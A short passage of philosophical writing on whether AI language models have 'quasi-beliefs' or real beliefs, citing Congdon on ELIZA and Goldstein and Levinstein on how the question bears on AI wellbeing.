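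The term "quasi-belief" can cause confusion if people start to use it to mean "not a real belief", which would need its own argument. It also covers many systems, because its definition concerns only behaviour. A sufficiently large lookup table would have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that we could say ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, quasi-desired to know more about them. He feels that the difference between ELIZA and a language model is more than one of degree, and thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs. An assessor who uses the term can also report what tests of the system's internals have found, for example that the same internal state affects both which file the system chooses and how it answers related questions.

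The concept of quasi-belief is enough for predicting a system's behaviour, but some questions depend on whether the system has real beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of wellbeing. According to one important theory, how well a being's life goes depends on whether its desires are satisfied, and many philosophers think that nothing can have desires without beliefs. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can be harmed would still have to find out whether its quasi-desires are real desires.
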